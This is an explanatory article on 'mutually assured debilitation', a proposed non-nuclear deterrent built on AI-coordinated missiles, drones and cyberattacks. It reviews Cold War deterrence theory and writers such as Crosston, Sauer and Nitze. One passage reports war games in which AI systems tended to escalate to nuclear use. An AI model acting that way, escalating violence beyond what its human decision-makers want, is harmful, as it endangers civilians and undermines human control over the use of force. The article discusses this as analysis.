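# Mutually assured debilitation as a replacement for nuclear mutually assured destruction

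## The proposal and the nuclear deterrence it would replace

Mutually assured debilitation is a proposed form of deterrence in which each of two rival states could disable much of the other's military infrastructure without nuclear weapons, even after being attacked first. Each state would threaten to do this with conventional missiles, drones and cyberattacks, using artificial intelligence to find targets and time the attacks. The proposal would replace mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other's society with nuclear weapons even if the other attacks first.

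In this sense, the phrase comes from *Imagining Deterrence Without Nuclear Weapons*, a short commentary published on 12 April 2024 in The Strategist, the journal of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. Its central idea is the disarming strike, a non-nuclear attack on leadership, communications, logistics and major weapon systems, meant to quickly remove an opponent's ability to wage offensive war. It argues that if both sides could do this to each other, even after being struck first, neither should want to start a war, and the nuclear powers might eventually give up their nuclear weapons. The Royal Australian Air Force's Runway website carries a three-point summary of the article but adds no evidence for its claims. Few other writers discuss the proposal by name, and most of the relevant arguments come from an older debate about whether conventional weapons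 can replace nuclear ones.

The term "mutually assured debilitation" predates the 2024 article. The political scientist Matthew Crosston (2011), in *World Gone Cyber MAD*, used it for a plan to deter cyberattacks. Crosston reasoned that attackers in cyberspace always beat defenders, so every major power is about equally exposed. He concluded that the United States should stop hoping for a good defence and openly build offensive cyber weapons. If its rivals did the same, he argued, each would fear crippling retaliation and none would strike first. His main example was the 2007 attack on Estonia, in which three weeks of junk traffic disrupted newspapers, mobile phones, emergency services and the country's largest bank. The attack did serious harm to a small state but fell far short of destroying it, and nobody proved that the Russian government had ordered it.

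The Strategist's later proposal is much more ambitious than Crosston's. Crosston wanted to deter cyberattacks with openly displayed weapons. The later proposal adds missiles, drones and electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, and would use the whole arsenal to replace nuclear deterrence. It also presents it as an advantage that a state need not reveal everything it has. Crosston later had doubts about whether debilitation would be mutual. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *It's a MAD MAD MAD Cyber World* (2014), Crosston acknowledged that many states might be unable to offset American cyber power, and left open whether the scheme could overcome that problem.

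Mutual assured AI malfunction is a separate idea with a similar name. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper about states racing to build AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect capable states to threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seems to endanger their survival. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) explains that they want to turn this impulse into a stable system of deterrence. That system is meant to restrain an AI race, whereas mutually assured debilitation is meant to deter war in general by threatening armed forces, with AI as one of the tools.

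### How mutually assured destruction works

Two states that can each destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons are not safe merely because they have those weapons, since a surprise attack might destroy them before anyone can launch them. If one state has 1,000 missiles and an attack destroys 950, its deterrent is the 50 that remain, and a careful enemy will have worked that out beforehand. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said that the United States had to base deterrence not "on what we have, but on what we would have left".

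Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, warned in his essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that his contemporaries were far too optimistic about the stability of deterrence. He wanted a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate effectively after absorbing an enemy's first attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he insisted that this capability was neither automatic nor easy to get. Unprotected missiles at fixed sites overseas would not provide it, since a well-coordinated attack would probably destroy them. Missile submarines are the usual example of a force that does, because an attacker cannot find them.

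If enough of a country's nuclear weapons can survive a first strike, an attacker has to expect the country to use them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes mutually assured destruction as a doctrine in which both sides have survivable weapons and the near-certainty of devastating retaliation deters each from attacking. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made assured destruction a planning standard. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* defines it as the "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack.

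The last step is that the damage would outweigh any gain from attacking. According to Live Science's *What is mutual assured destruction?*, McNamara estimated that this required a force with the explosive power of 400 million tons of TNT, or a few hundred missiles by some planners' count. The full phrase, including "mutual", came from the military analyst Donald Brennan, who opposed the policy and thought it did little for American security in the long run.

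When all these steps hold, the result is first-strike stability, a situation in which neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. Daniel Ellsberg, also at RAND, gave the idea a formal shape in 1960 by comparing the payoffs of striking first and striking second, as Geist (2015), in *Deterrence Stability in the Cyber Age*, recounts. A simplified version goes like this. Let *p* be the chance that the other side is about to attack, *P* the value of continued peace, *S* the value of striking second and *F* the value of striking first. A government does better to wait as long as

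*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *P* > *F*.

A government might value peace at 0 and striking second at −100. If the enemy's submarines will retaliate in any case, striking first is nearly as bad, say −95, and waiting is better unless the government is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If a first strike could disarm the enemy and bring the cost down to −20, striking first becomes the better choice once the government is just over 20 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, and Ellsberg admitted that the real ones are uncertain and open to dispute, but they show why strategists cared so much about whether weapons could survive a first strike. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), delivered in San Francisco, McNamara said that the United States must never let another country acquire a first-strike capability against it, because the United States would then lose its own ability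 to deter.

Scholars dispute how much credit this arrangement deserves for the absence of war between the superpowers. Herzog (2025), in *Getting Beyond Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that crediting it treats events that never happened as proof of success, and that close calls and accidents point to luck more than design. The former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans writes in *Reviving nuclear arms control diplomacy* that nine countries hold over 12,200 warheads, that some 2,000 American and Russian weapons are on high alert, and that a president would have four to eight minutes to decide whether to launch. These dangers make a replacement appealing, but it would still have to work, and Herzog's objection applies to it with more force because it has no record.

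### Punishment, denial and counterforce

A state can deter an attack in two ways. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker in return, and deterrence by denial means making the attack unlikely to succeed. An earlier article in The Strategist gives the example of a state that expects an invasion. The state can practise denial by putting more troops and weapons on the territory in question, or punishment by threatening penalties such as nuclear or economic retaliation. Denial is more direct, and the opponent can more easily see what the defender intends.

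Mutually assured destruction deters almost entirely by threatening punishment and does nothing to stop incoming missiles. The superpowers had to rely on the threat of retaliation because denial was, in Geist's words, an "impossible dream" with Cold War nuclear weapons.

American planners looked for alternatives to destroying cities. One was counterforce, which means targeting an opponent's military forces, especially its nuclear forces, rather than its cities and economy. The best-known example is Defense Secretary McNamara's "No Cities" speech (1962), which announced that if Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States would aim to destroy the enemy's military forces and spare its civilians. The speech caused a furor, and McNamara soon played the idea down. Counterforce is more humane than targeting cities in that it aims to spare civilians, but weapons that can destroy an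 enemy's missiles in retaliation can also destroy them in a surprise attack, and the enemy cannot know which use is intended. By 1971, in a passage that Geist quotes, President Nixon was promising American forces that the Soviet Union could not reasonably see as threatening "a disarming attack".

Mutually assured debilitation does not fit neatly into these terms. The Strategist correctly distinguishes its disarming strike from nuclear counterforce, since the strike uses no nuclear weapons. But the targets are military, as in counterforce, and the article describes two different threats against them. The first is that an aggressor might find its forces paralysed before it could launch an attack, which is denial and requires the defender to move first. The second is precise and devastating retaliation, which is punishment and requires the defender's own forces to survive. A state that builds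 for the first will seem to its neighbour very much like a state preparing the attack that Nixon disclaimed.

Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that a threat deters only if the adversary believes that the state making it can and will carry it out, and that the adversary will not suffer if it holds back. Threats against cities can provide this reassurance because a state has little military reason to burn a city unprovoked, but threats against an army's communications and supply lines provide it less easily because disabling them is a sensible way to open a war.

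### What a successor would have to reproduce

The damage threatened by a non-nuclear replacement would have to be as certain, intolerable, hard to defend against and obvious to both sides in advance as the damage from nuclear weapons. The replacement would also have to deter more than a massive surprise attack. In the draft memorandum, McNamara wanted deterrence to prevent Soviet escalation from a local war as well, and Defense Priorities credits nuclear weapons with suppressing conventional war between nuclear-armed states, because leaders fear it might escalate.

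Strategists disagreed from the start about how certain the damage has to be. The Diplomat's *Nuclear Stability in the 21st Century* (2024) describes two schools. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, held that deterrence is more or less automatic, because an attacker can never be sure of having destroyed the enemy's entire arsenal. Wohlstetter thought that deterrence required large and survivable forces. Brodie's position depends heavily on how destructive nuclear weapons are. In the simplest model, a threat deters when the probability of retaliation multiplied by the damage it would do exceeds what the aggressor hopes to gain. If the gain is 10, in arbitrary units, and nuclear retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage, any chance of retaliation above one in a hundred is enough to deter. If debilitation would do 20 units of damage, the chance has to be better than one in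 two. A replacement that does less harm therefore cannot rely on Brodie's argument and has to meet Wohlstetter's standard, or probably a stricter one.

Nuclear weapons would do intolerable damage almost regardless of how many got through. *Nuclear Wars Cannot Be Won*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that even one weapon getting through a state's defences would do unacceptable harm. It draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that the risk of nuclear war deterred states and that the exact balance of forces mattered little. A nuclear threat can therefore deter even if most of the missiles would be lost or miss their targets, because the rest would still do more damage than any government would accept. A disarming strike that went equally wrong might leave the enemy with a working army.

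Defences could not remove the vulnerability to nuclear attack, partly because of their cost. In the early 1960s the US Air Force general Glenn Kent led a study of every programme that might limit the damage from a Soviet attack, including missile defences, warning systems and fallout shelters. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that the main conclusion was that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment with a larger attack, at less expense. As a result, American policy moved towards a secure second-strike force. At the Glassboro summit in June 1967, McNamara tried to explain to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch why missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin was "bemused" by the idea, according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021). Three months later McNamara argued in a speech that if the United States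 built a heavy missile defence, the Soviets would increase their offensive forces until they had cancelled it out, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records.

The last of the four, and the easiest to overlook, is that both sides could work out the results of a nuclear war without fighting one. Geist describes how they did it. Reconnaissance satellites allowed analysts to count the other side's bombers and missiles. The analysts argued fiercely about the yield and accuracy of Soviet warheads, but their estimates were uncertain by well under a factor of ten, and many of the disputed values hardly changed the results. Nearly all the models were calculations of distances and areas. An analyst who knew a missile's accuracy and the hardness of its target could use a slide rule to find the probability of destroying the target. The weapons' effects stayed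 constant for decades, and new kinds of missile appeared only after years of warning.

Geist told this history to show that cyber weapons have no equivalent. A new one with effects nobody has seen before can appear overnight, and a routine software patch can make an old one useless. Predicting an attack's effects requires mapping how each part of a network depends on the others, and a small error in the map can change the result completely. This is a problem for Crosston's version of mutually assured debilitation, which relies entirely on cyber weapons, but for only part of the 2024 version, because an opponent can estimate a conventional missile's range, accuracy and blast radius in much the old way.

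## The case for replacing nuclear weapons

Advocates of replacing nuclear weapons must show that another force could deter a rival and that relying on that force alone would be better than keeping nuclear weapons alongside it. The Strategist's 2024 article mainly describes the replacement force. Tom Sauer, a professor of international politics at the University of Antwerp, has made the fuller argument for giving up nuclear weapons, though he writes about modern conventional weapons in general and does not use the phrase "mutually assured debilitation".

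### The Strategist's premises

The Strategist proposes a disarming strike meant to break the connections an army depends on. An army can keep most of its soldiers and tanks and still be unable to invade if its headquarters cannot communicate with its units and the units cannot get fuel.

AI would combine data from many sensors and intelligence sources to find targets, and would time the strikes to disrupt the enemy as much as possible while harming few civilians. In the article's main example, swarms of AI-guided drones and missiles find and destroy command posts, communication hubs, supply lines and offensive forces within minutes. The article describes no test or exercise in which a force has done this.

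AI would also help the defender survive an attack. A dense network of sensors and interceptors would shoot down incoming missiles, and the defender would hide drones and uncrewed vehicles beforehand, ready to "retaliate when ordered". Someone must still be alive to give that order and able to transmit it, but the attacker would target leadership and communications first. Forces that could act more independently would ease this problem but leave more of the decision to machines, which is one of the concerns raised in the article.

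The whole argument can be set out as six premises:

1. Non-nuclear strikes can quickly disable much of a state's military machine.
2. AI can find the targets and coordinate the attacks well enough to make such strikes work.
3. Each side can disperse and hide enough of its own strike force to retaliate after being attacked first.
4. Each government believes that the other can do all this, even though neither has seen everything the other has.
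5. The loss of its military machine would cost a government more than it could hope to gain from a war.
6. Governments will not use these weapons so much more readily than nuclear ones that additional wars cancel out the lives saved in each.

If all six hold, neither side has a reason to attack, a failure of deterrence kills far fewer people than a nuclear war would, and the nuclear powers can eventually retire their nuclear weapons.

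Premises 1 and 3 can both be true if they concern different targets. Premise 1 requires armed forces to be easy to disable, and premise 3 requires some of them to be hard to destroy. Headquarters, fuel depots and airfields are large and mostly stay where they are, while a few hundred drones in sheds and shipping containers are small and scattered. A country could therefore lose the means to invade its neighbour and still be able to hurt it. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to reconcile, because an AI system that is good at finding an enemy's launchers should also be good at finding hidden drones. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's view that AI may make military deception more effective and so keep the battlefield obscure. If Geist is right, the hidden drones are safer, but premise 2 is less likely to hold.

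The article offers little support for premise 5, saying only that the prospect of paralysis would give an aggressor "serious pause". It also acknowledges that states might launch cyberattacks and strategic strikes with less forethought than they would give to nuclear weapons, which could undermine premise 6. The other problems it raises are hacking, biased algorithms, errors in automated decisions, and unclear international law on cyberattacks and AI warfare.

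The article replies that nuclear deterrence is too dangerous to keep. It mentions Russian nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that it counts as another near miss. It also cites war games in which AI systems tended to resort to nuclear weapons. Those results are a good reason to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, but they are also a reason to doubt that AI should coordinate a strike on a rival's leadership in the middle of a crisis, as the article proposes.

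### Why Sauer thinks nuclear threats are weak

In *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, Sauer (2024) thinks, much as Herzog does, that the absence of war proves little about whether nuclear deterrence works, though he does not try to prove that it has failed. For instance, he thinks European integration probably explains the peace between France and Germany since 1945 much better than French nuclear weapons do. He regards the benefits of nuclear weapons as uncertain and their risks as well known, including false alarms, accidents and unauthorised launches. If the benefits are this uncertain, an alternative does not have to match a proven record of preventing war.

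His central claim is that nuclear weapons are too destructive for anyone to use, so an opponent may not believe a threat to use them. Large-scale use could end civilisation. It would also break international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war, except in unusual cases such as an attack on an aircraft carrier at sea.

Sauer supports this with cases in which states attacked nuclear powers. Arab states attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, Iran launched air attacks on Israel, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region. Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces occupied parts of Indian Kashmir, and about 1,000 people died in the fighting that followed. Nuclear weapons may prevent large wars but fail to prevent small ones, a pattern strategists call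 the stability–instability paradox.

These cases show that nuclear weapons fail to deter many limited attacks, but they are poor evidence that conventional weapons would do better. Israel, Britain, Russia and India all had strong conventional forces, which did not deter the attackers either. In the Falklands, the Argentine junta did not expect Britain to fight back, but Britain retook the islands with conventional forces. A more usable weapon helps only if the opponent believes that its owner will use it.

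The legal argument has a similar limit. An aggressor wants to know what a government would do after an attack, and law might not restrain a government that feared for its survival. Sauer's point is stronger when less is at stake. It is hard to imagine a president killing hundreds of thousands of civilians over a border district, but one might order a missile strike on the airfield that supported the invasion.

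### Why conventional missiles might be more believable

Sauer wants to rely on what he calls strategic conventional weapons, meaning advanced non-nuclear weapons designed for tasks that can affect a whole war. He includes ballistic and cruise missiles, drones, aircraft, and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way to their targets. A country could use these weapons in proportion to the attack it had suffered and could at least try to spare civilians, which Sauer thinks makes the threat more credible.

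The weapons must also be able to do serious damage, and Sauer's evidence that they can is mostly about accuracy. He cites a comparison of how many aircraft were needed to cause the same destruction in different periods. It would have taken 4,500 B-17 bombers dropping two bombs each in the Second World War and 95 F-105s in Vietnam, but by the 1980s a single F-117 with one bomb of about 900 kilograms was enough. Sauer also quotes Nikolai Sokov, an arms control specialist in Vienna, who thinks long-range precision weapons can severely degrade an opponent's industry, transport networks and command systems as well as its armed forces.

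Sokov's list complicates the legal argument because factories, railways and telephone networks also serve civilians. As a conventional campaign expands from precise strikes on military targets, such as headquarters, to a country's industry and transport, it does damage that an aggressor would find harder to bear. It therefore deters more, but it also becomes harder to defend as a discriminate use of force.

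Sauer's best current example is South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons. Its own main deterrent against nuclear-armed North Korea is precision missiles, which it uses partly to threaten the North's leadership. This is evidence that a government will invest heavily in a conventional threat against a nuclear-armed enemy. But as Sauer notes, American nuclear weapons also protect South Korea, so nobody can tell how well its missiles would deter the North by themselves.

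### Whether new technology is undermining nuclear forces anyway

Sauer's other main argument is that nuclear deterrence is becoming less stable whether or not anyone replaces it. New weapons threaten nuclear forces in three ways. Jamming, cyberattacks or conventional missiles could blind the radars and satellites that warn of an attack. Cyberattacks and accurate missiles could disable some of the nuclear weapons themselves. Attacks on command systems could prevent a government from giving orders to its remaining forces. A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early, a problem strategists call "use them or lose them".

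Submarines matter most here because the second-strike capability of several nuclear powers depends on keeping their submarines hidden. Sauer thinks that AI, large data sets and swarms of underwater drones could eventually reveal where they are, but he cites several experts who doubt it. One of his reviewers pointed out that an attacker who had found the submarines would still need a way to destroy them.

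Sauer considers four responses. Governments could ban the new technologies, but he thinks this is very unlikely, especially for AI, which has many civilian uses. They could negotiate limits, but mistrust between states and the pace of technical change would make limits hard to agree on and keep. They could keep smaller nuclear forces meant only for retaliation and take them off high alert. He thinks this would be safer than present policy, but a smaller force would depend more on its submarines and mobile missiles staying hidden. He prefers the fourth response, which is to eliminate nuclear weapons and keep some or all of the new technologies. Nobody could then mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, and no state would feel pressure to launch its nuclear weapons before losing them.

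This solves the problem for nuclear weapons, but it could recur with conventional weapons. Sensors that can find a submarine in the open ocean should be able to find many missile trucks and drone containers on land, and a government that expected to lose its conventional missiles in the first hour would also have a reason to fire them early. The results would be much less terrible than nuclear war. Still, Sauer's evidence that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable is also evidence against premise 3, which depends on a conventional strike force surviving.

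Sauer's two arguments are also in some tension. If nuclear weapons are so destructive that nobody will use them, the danger of nuclear war should be small, yet he thinks it is growing. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to distinguish a deliberate decision from a panicked or mistaken one. A leader might never order nuclear retaliation after calm reflection but still launch because of a false warning. But an aggressor can see this too, and the risk that a war with a nuclear power could get out of control is a reason not to start one, even when the explicit threat of retaliation is hard to believe.

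### The middle ground and Sauer's conditions

Sauer (2025), in *The Ultimate Deterrent*, restates the argument for a general audience using the story of Goldilocks. Earlier conventional weapons could not do enough damage to deter reliably, and nuclear weapons do so much that the threat to use them is not credible. Modern conventional missiles are fast, accurate and destructive enough to frighten an opponent, but limited enough that a government might fire them.

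In his 2024 paper, Sauer suggests that there were so many wars before nuclear weapons existed partly because conventional weapons were weaker then. But the armies of 1914 and 1939 did enormous damage, so weakness cannot be the whole explanation. Speed may matter more, because those armies needed years to ruin a country and a government could begin a war hoping to win before the worst happened. Missiles that can reach any target quickly would make that hope less realistic, if there were enough of them.

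Sauer attaches demanding conditions to the change. Every nuclear-armed state would have to take part, with intrusive inspections and sanctions for states that cheated. He also wants to reform the UN Security Council, for example by making India a permanent member, and to strengthen collective security, in which states jointly defend any member that is attacked. His proposals for collective security include limits on conventional weapons. The process would be gradual, but Sauer does not lay out the steps because his aim is to persuade governments that the goal is worth pursuing.

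But he advises European Union members to build up conventional missiles to replace nuclear weapons, not just supplement them, and he would like the EU to become a zone free of nuclear weapons. He calls this realistic only if Russia and the other nuclear powers also give theirs up.

RUSI's *Reducing Global Reliance on Nuclear Deterrence* distinguishes between gradually relying less on nuclear weapons and rejecting them as illegitimate. Sauer does both. He thinks nuclear weapons are illegitimate under existing treaties, but he accepts that states which fear each other will want some deterrent, so he proposes missiles instead. Many supporters of disarmament argue only that nuclear weapons are illegitimate, and so have no answer for a government that asks what will protect it without them.

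His conditions make the plan safer but harder to carry out. Governments that could agree on intrusive inspections, a reformed Security Council and joint defence would already trust each other far more than they do now, so they would have less need of a deterrent. The conditions are also hard to reconcile with the Strategist's proposal. Inspectors can enforce a limit on missiles and drones only if they can count them, but premises 3 and 4 rely on forces that stay hidden and capabilities that states do not fully disclose.

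Sauer accepts that conventional deterrence could fail, but he calls the choice between nuclear weapons and more frequent major wars false, because major wars also happen in a world with nuclear weapons.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Sauer presents his plan as the next step in a debate that began during the Cold War. Most earlier writers wanted less change than he does, and several wanted to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

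Sauer quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who wrote in an article in the winter of 1983–84 that "in today's world, credible retaliation means conventional retaliation". Huntington does not seem to have been calling for the replacement of nuclear weapons. Four years later he was a member of a US government commission whose report recommended keeping them, and all the members endorsed its conclusions.

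That report was the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy's *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988). Fred Iklé co-chaired the commission with Albert Wohlstetter, who had warned thirty years earlier that deterrence was less stable than people assumed. They thought American planners worried too much about two extreme cases, an all-out Soviet nuclear attack and a massive invasion of Western Europe. In more likely wars, they argued, the United States could not rely on threats that would destroy it if carried out, because an opponent would eventually treat them as bluffs.

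Replacing nuclear warheads with conventional ones depended on accuracy. In the simplest model of an explosion, the distance at which it does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its power. A one-megaton nuclear warhead that lands 1,000 metres from a target therefore puts roughly the same blast pressure on it as one ton of ordinary explosive landing 10 metres away. The commission calculated that some cruise missiles of the time were already accurate enough to destroy hardened military targets with conventional warheads, and expected the same of some intercontinental missiles in the 1990s. The United States had a third more nuclear weapons in 1967 than in 1988, and the commission attributed the decline mainly to conventional weapons having already taken over most anti-aircraft and anti-submarine work.

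The Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy wanted to supplement nuclear weapons rather than replace them. It argued that nuclear weapons discouraged an invader from massing its troops, and that the ability to answer a limited nuclear attack in kind made such an attack less tempting. It also considered an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons unrealistic for the foreseeable future.

The 1991 Gulf War demonstrated the idea. That year William Perry, later the US defense secretary, wrote that the new conventional capability "adds a powerful dimension" to America's ability to deter war, according to Sauer. The word "adds" suggests that he saw it as a supplement to nuclear weapons. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear arms, went further in The Washington Post's *Is It Time to Junk the Nukes?* (1994). He proposed converting America's principal deterrent from nuclear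 weapons to one based "at least in part" on precise conventional weapons. He argued that Iraq had ignored its opponents' nuclear weapons, even when it fired missiles at Israel, and that conventional weapons might one day deter far better "if only because we can-and will-use them".

Despite the headline, Nitze still wanted the United States to maintain an overwhelming nuclear force, and he acknowledged that American conventional weapons could not yet overcome an arsenal like Russia's. The National Academies' *Contemporary Strategic Deterrence and Precision-Guided Munitions* repeats several of his passages almost word for word and is more explicit about keeping nuclear weapons alongside conventional ones: "we should have both."

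Five years later, Nitze had changed his position. In *A Threat Mostly To Ourselves*, Nitze (1999) saw no compelling reason why the United States should not give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. He could think of no target the country could hit with a nuclear weapon without killing many innocent people. American conventional weapons could land within three feet of their target, and at that distance even a modern equivalent of a stick of dynamite would destroy most things on or near the surface.

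Of these earlier writers, only Nitze in 1999 clearly called for full replacement, and his version was not mutual. He wanted the United States to preemptively destroy hostile states' nuclear capabilities with conventional weapons whenever it had unambiguous evidence that those states intended to use those capabilities for their own gain. This assumes that the United States could hit its opponents much harder than they could hit back. The Gulf War showed that precision weapons could rapidly disable a weaker country's army, but mutually assured debilitation depends on how two equally armed states would behave when each could do this to the other, which the war did not show.

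Later American plans ran into this problem. The George W. Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles to hit any target in the world within an hour. It put the idea on hold, Sauer writes, partly because Congress objected and partly because a conventional missile might look like a nuclear one. The Obama administration revived the plan with separate missiles for conventional warheads. Russia feared that such missiles, combined with American missile defences, would allow the United States to strike first, and invested heavily in hypersonic missiles. In 2017 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that deterrence might gradually shift to non-nuclear weapons. But Sauer acknowledges that the United States, Russia and China all treat conventional deterrence as a complement to nuclear deterrence in their strategic documents.

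### How credibility trades off against severity

Writers from Huntington to Sauer have argued that a smaller punishment can deter more than a larger one if the opponent is more likely to believe it will be carried out. The earlier model, which multiplies the probability of retaliation by the damage, shows when this is true. Nuclear retaliation again does 1,000 units of damage to the aggressor, and conventional retaliation does 20. The probabilities below are the aggressor's estimates, and all the numbers are invented.

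| What the aggressor wants to do | Expected gain | Nuclear threat | Conventional threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize a border district | 10 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 |
| Conquer the whole country | 50 | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |

In the border district, only the conventional threat deters the aggressor. The aggressor gives nuclear retaliation one chance in a thousand, so the expected loss from it is far smaller than the gain. Sauer's argument is most convincing in cases like this, which resemble the Falklands and Kashmir more than a world war.

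The result is reversed when the aggressor wants to conquer the whole country. Nuclear retaliation is more credible because the defender's survival is at stake, and even a one-in-ten chance of it outweighs the gain. The conventional threat fails even though the aggressor is almost sure that the defender will carry it out. Even certain retaliation would inflict a loss of only 20, which is less than the gain.

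With these numbers, conventional retaliation deters more only if it is more than 50 times as likely as nuclear retaliation. If the aggressor thinks the chance of nuclear retaliation is above 2 per cent, even certain conventional retaliation would deter less. If conventional strikes could do 100 units of damage instead of 20, that threshold would rise to 10 per cent. Sauer's claim about the middle ground therefore depends heavily on how much damage conventional strikes can do, which he does not estimate.

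The model also assumes that leaders weigh an unlikely catastrophe in strict proportion to its probability. Some may ignore a one-in-a-thousand risk, which would strengthen Sauer's case. Others may fear nuclear war far more than its probability warrants, which would strengthen the case for keeping nuclear weapons.

Even where the credibility argument works, it is a reason to acquire conventional missiles, not to give up nuclear weapons. A state that keeps both can make both threats, and in the table their combined force is 13 for the border district and 118 for the conquest. Scrapping nuclear weapons is justified only if the danger of having them, through accidents, false alarms and pressure to launch early, outweighs the loss of deterrence against the largest wars. Sauer believes it probably does, but he accepts that the benefits and drawbacks of a world without nuclear weapons still need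 careful assessment.

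## Keeping nuclear weapons in reserve

A government can agree with Sauer that conventional threats are more believable in small wars and still keep its nuclear weapons. It can rely mainly on missiles, drones and ordinary armed forces for deterrence, and hold back a small nuclear force in case an enemy launches a nuclear attack or threatens the country's survival. RUSI recommends a mild version of this, advising nuclear-armed states to narrow their nuclear doctrines and rely more on non-nuclear deterrence. The writers who favour this middle position do not discuss mutually assured debilitation by name, but they go into much more detail than The Strategist about which targets conventional weapons should hit or avoid.

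### A plan for Europe

Desmaele and Cooper (2026), in *A hole in the nuclear umbrella?*, want Europe to be able to deter Russia even if it can no longer count on the United States. Some strategists want Britain and France to develop low-yield nuclear weapons for limited use near the front. They reason that Russia would not expect France to fire its submarine missiles to defend Estonia, because Russia could destroy Paris in return, but might expect France to use one low-yield weapon against an invading army.

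Desmaele and Cooper object that nobody knows how to keep a nuclear war small. According to historians they cite, the Soviet General Staff expected any major war in Europe to end in mutual nuclear devastation, although Soviet doctrine formally allowed for a limited one. In October 2022, when American intelligence suggested that Russia might be planning to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, President Biden doubted that anyone could easily do so and "not end up with Armageddon". Critics of new American missiles in Europe in the 1980s used to say "The shorter the range, the deader the Germans", since even a nuclear war confined to Europe might ruin the countries NATO was defending.

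Under this plan, conventional forces would handle nearly everything short of a large nuclear attack. NATO's European members would build armies and air forces strong enough to stop an invasion, and protect them by dispersing them, hardening their bases and adding air and missile defences. Long-range precision missiles would attack Russian air defences and missile launchers, and could also hit arms factories, supply hubs and airfields inside Russia. Strategists call such strikes horizontal escalation because they spread the war to new places without using more destructive weapons.

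Britain, France and the United States would keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a first strike, but would have no options for limited use. This reserve would cover the worst cases, such as a pre-emptive nuclear strike or large-scale nuclear blackmail. Desmaele and Cooper do not call for unilateral disarmament, though they hope their plan would make arms control easier. For example, the United States might eventually withdraw its nuclear bombs from Europe in exchange for limits on Russia's tactical nuclear weapons.

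Suppose Russian troops seized a strip of Estonia and NATO could not immediately push them out. NATO would start destroying the depots, air defences and airfields that supported the troops, and Russia would have to decide whether the strip was worth the losses. NATO would not need to threaten nuclear war. If Russia threatened it, NATO's nuclear reserve would make a large nuclear attack suicidal.

The plan rules out attacks on cities, strategic nuclear forces and the Russian leadership. This is its sharpest difference from The Strategist's disarming strike, which includes leadership among its targets. A president who expected NATO to kill him at the start of a war would have little reason to show restraint. Brookings' *Reasonable sufficiency should guide Europe's search for nuclear deterrence* also favors conventional retaliation but is less cautious. It proposes that Europe promise never to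 use nuclear weapons first, and answer a "demonstrative" Russian nuclear strike with conventional missiles aimed at valuable targets, including Russia's high command.

That demonstrative strike is the hardest case for any such plan. If Russia exploded one low-yield weapon over a Polish airfield, NATO would have to choose between a conventional response, which might look weak, and a strategic nuclear one, which might end in the destruction of Europe. *Flexible Response 2.0* (Peters and Keay, 2026), written for the conservative American think tank the Heritage Foundation, therefore argues that the United States should maintain flexible nuclear forces in Europe that could manage escalation. Peters and Keay agree with Desmaele and Cooper that Europeans should take the main responsibility for conventional defence, but disagree with them over whether NATO needs something between a conventional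 missile and a strategic nuclear one.

Some evidence suggests that real officials would choose the conventional response. Desmaele and Cooper cite a report that the Biden administration had gamed out answering Russian tactical nuclear use with conventional forces alone. Mount (2025), in *Conventional Deterrence of Nuclear Use*, took former senior American officials individually through a scenario in which they had to deter a North Korean nuclear attack. In some cases they were likely to prefer conventional options, because nuclear threats carried drawbacks, risks and uncertainty. But how Americans prefer to make a threat does not show whether a conventional threat would frighten a North Korean or Russian leader enough to deter them.

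### What the European plan leaves open

Desmaele and Cooper acknowledge several gaps. The largest is that they do not calculate how many missiles Europe would need, what they would cost or how long they would take to build. These numbers matter more for denial than for punishment. A few missiles can punish Russia by wrecking a few factories, but disrupting an offensive may require a very large number of strikes, from launchers that survive and with missiles that can get through Russian defences. Desmaele and Cooper warn that a merely symbolic force could provoke Russia and waste money. They take some comfort from an estimate that Europe could meet NATO's current plans without the United States for about 3.5 per cent of GDP, the share that NATO members have promised to spend on their forces by 2035.

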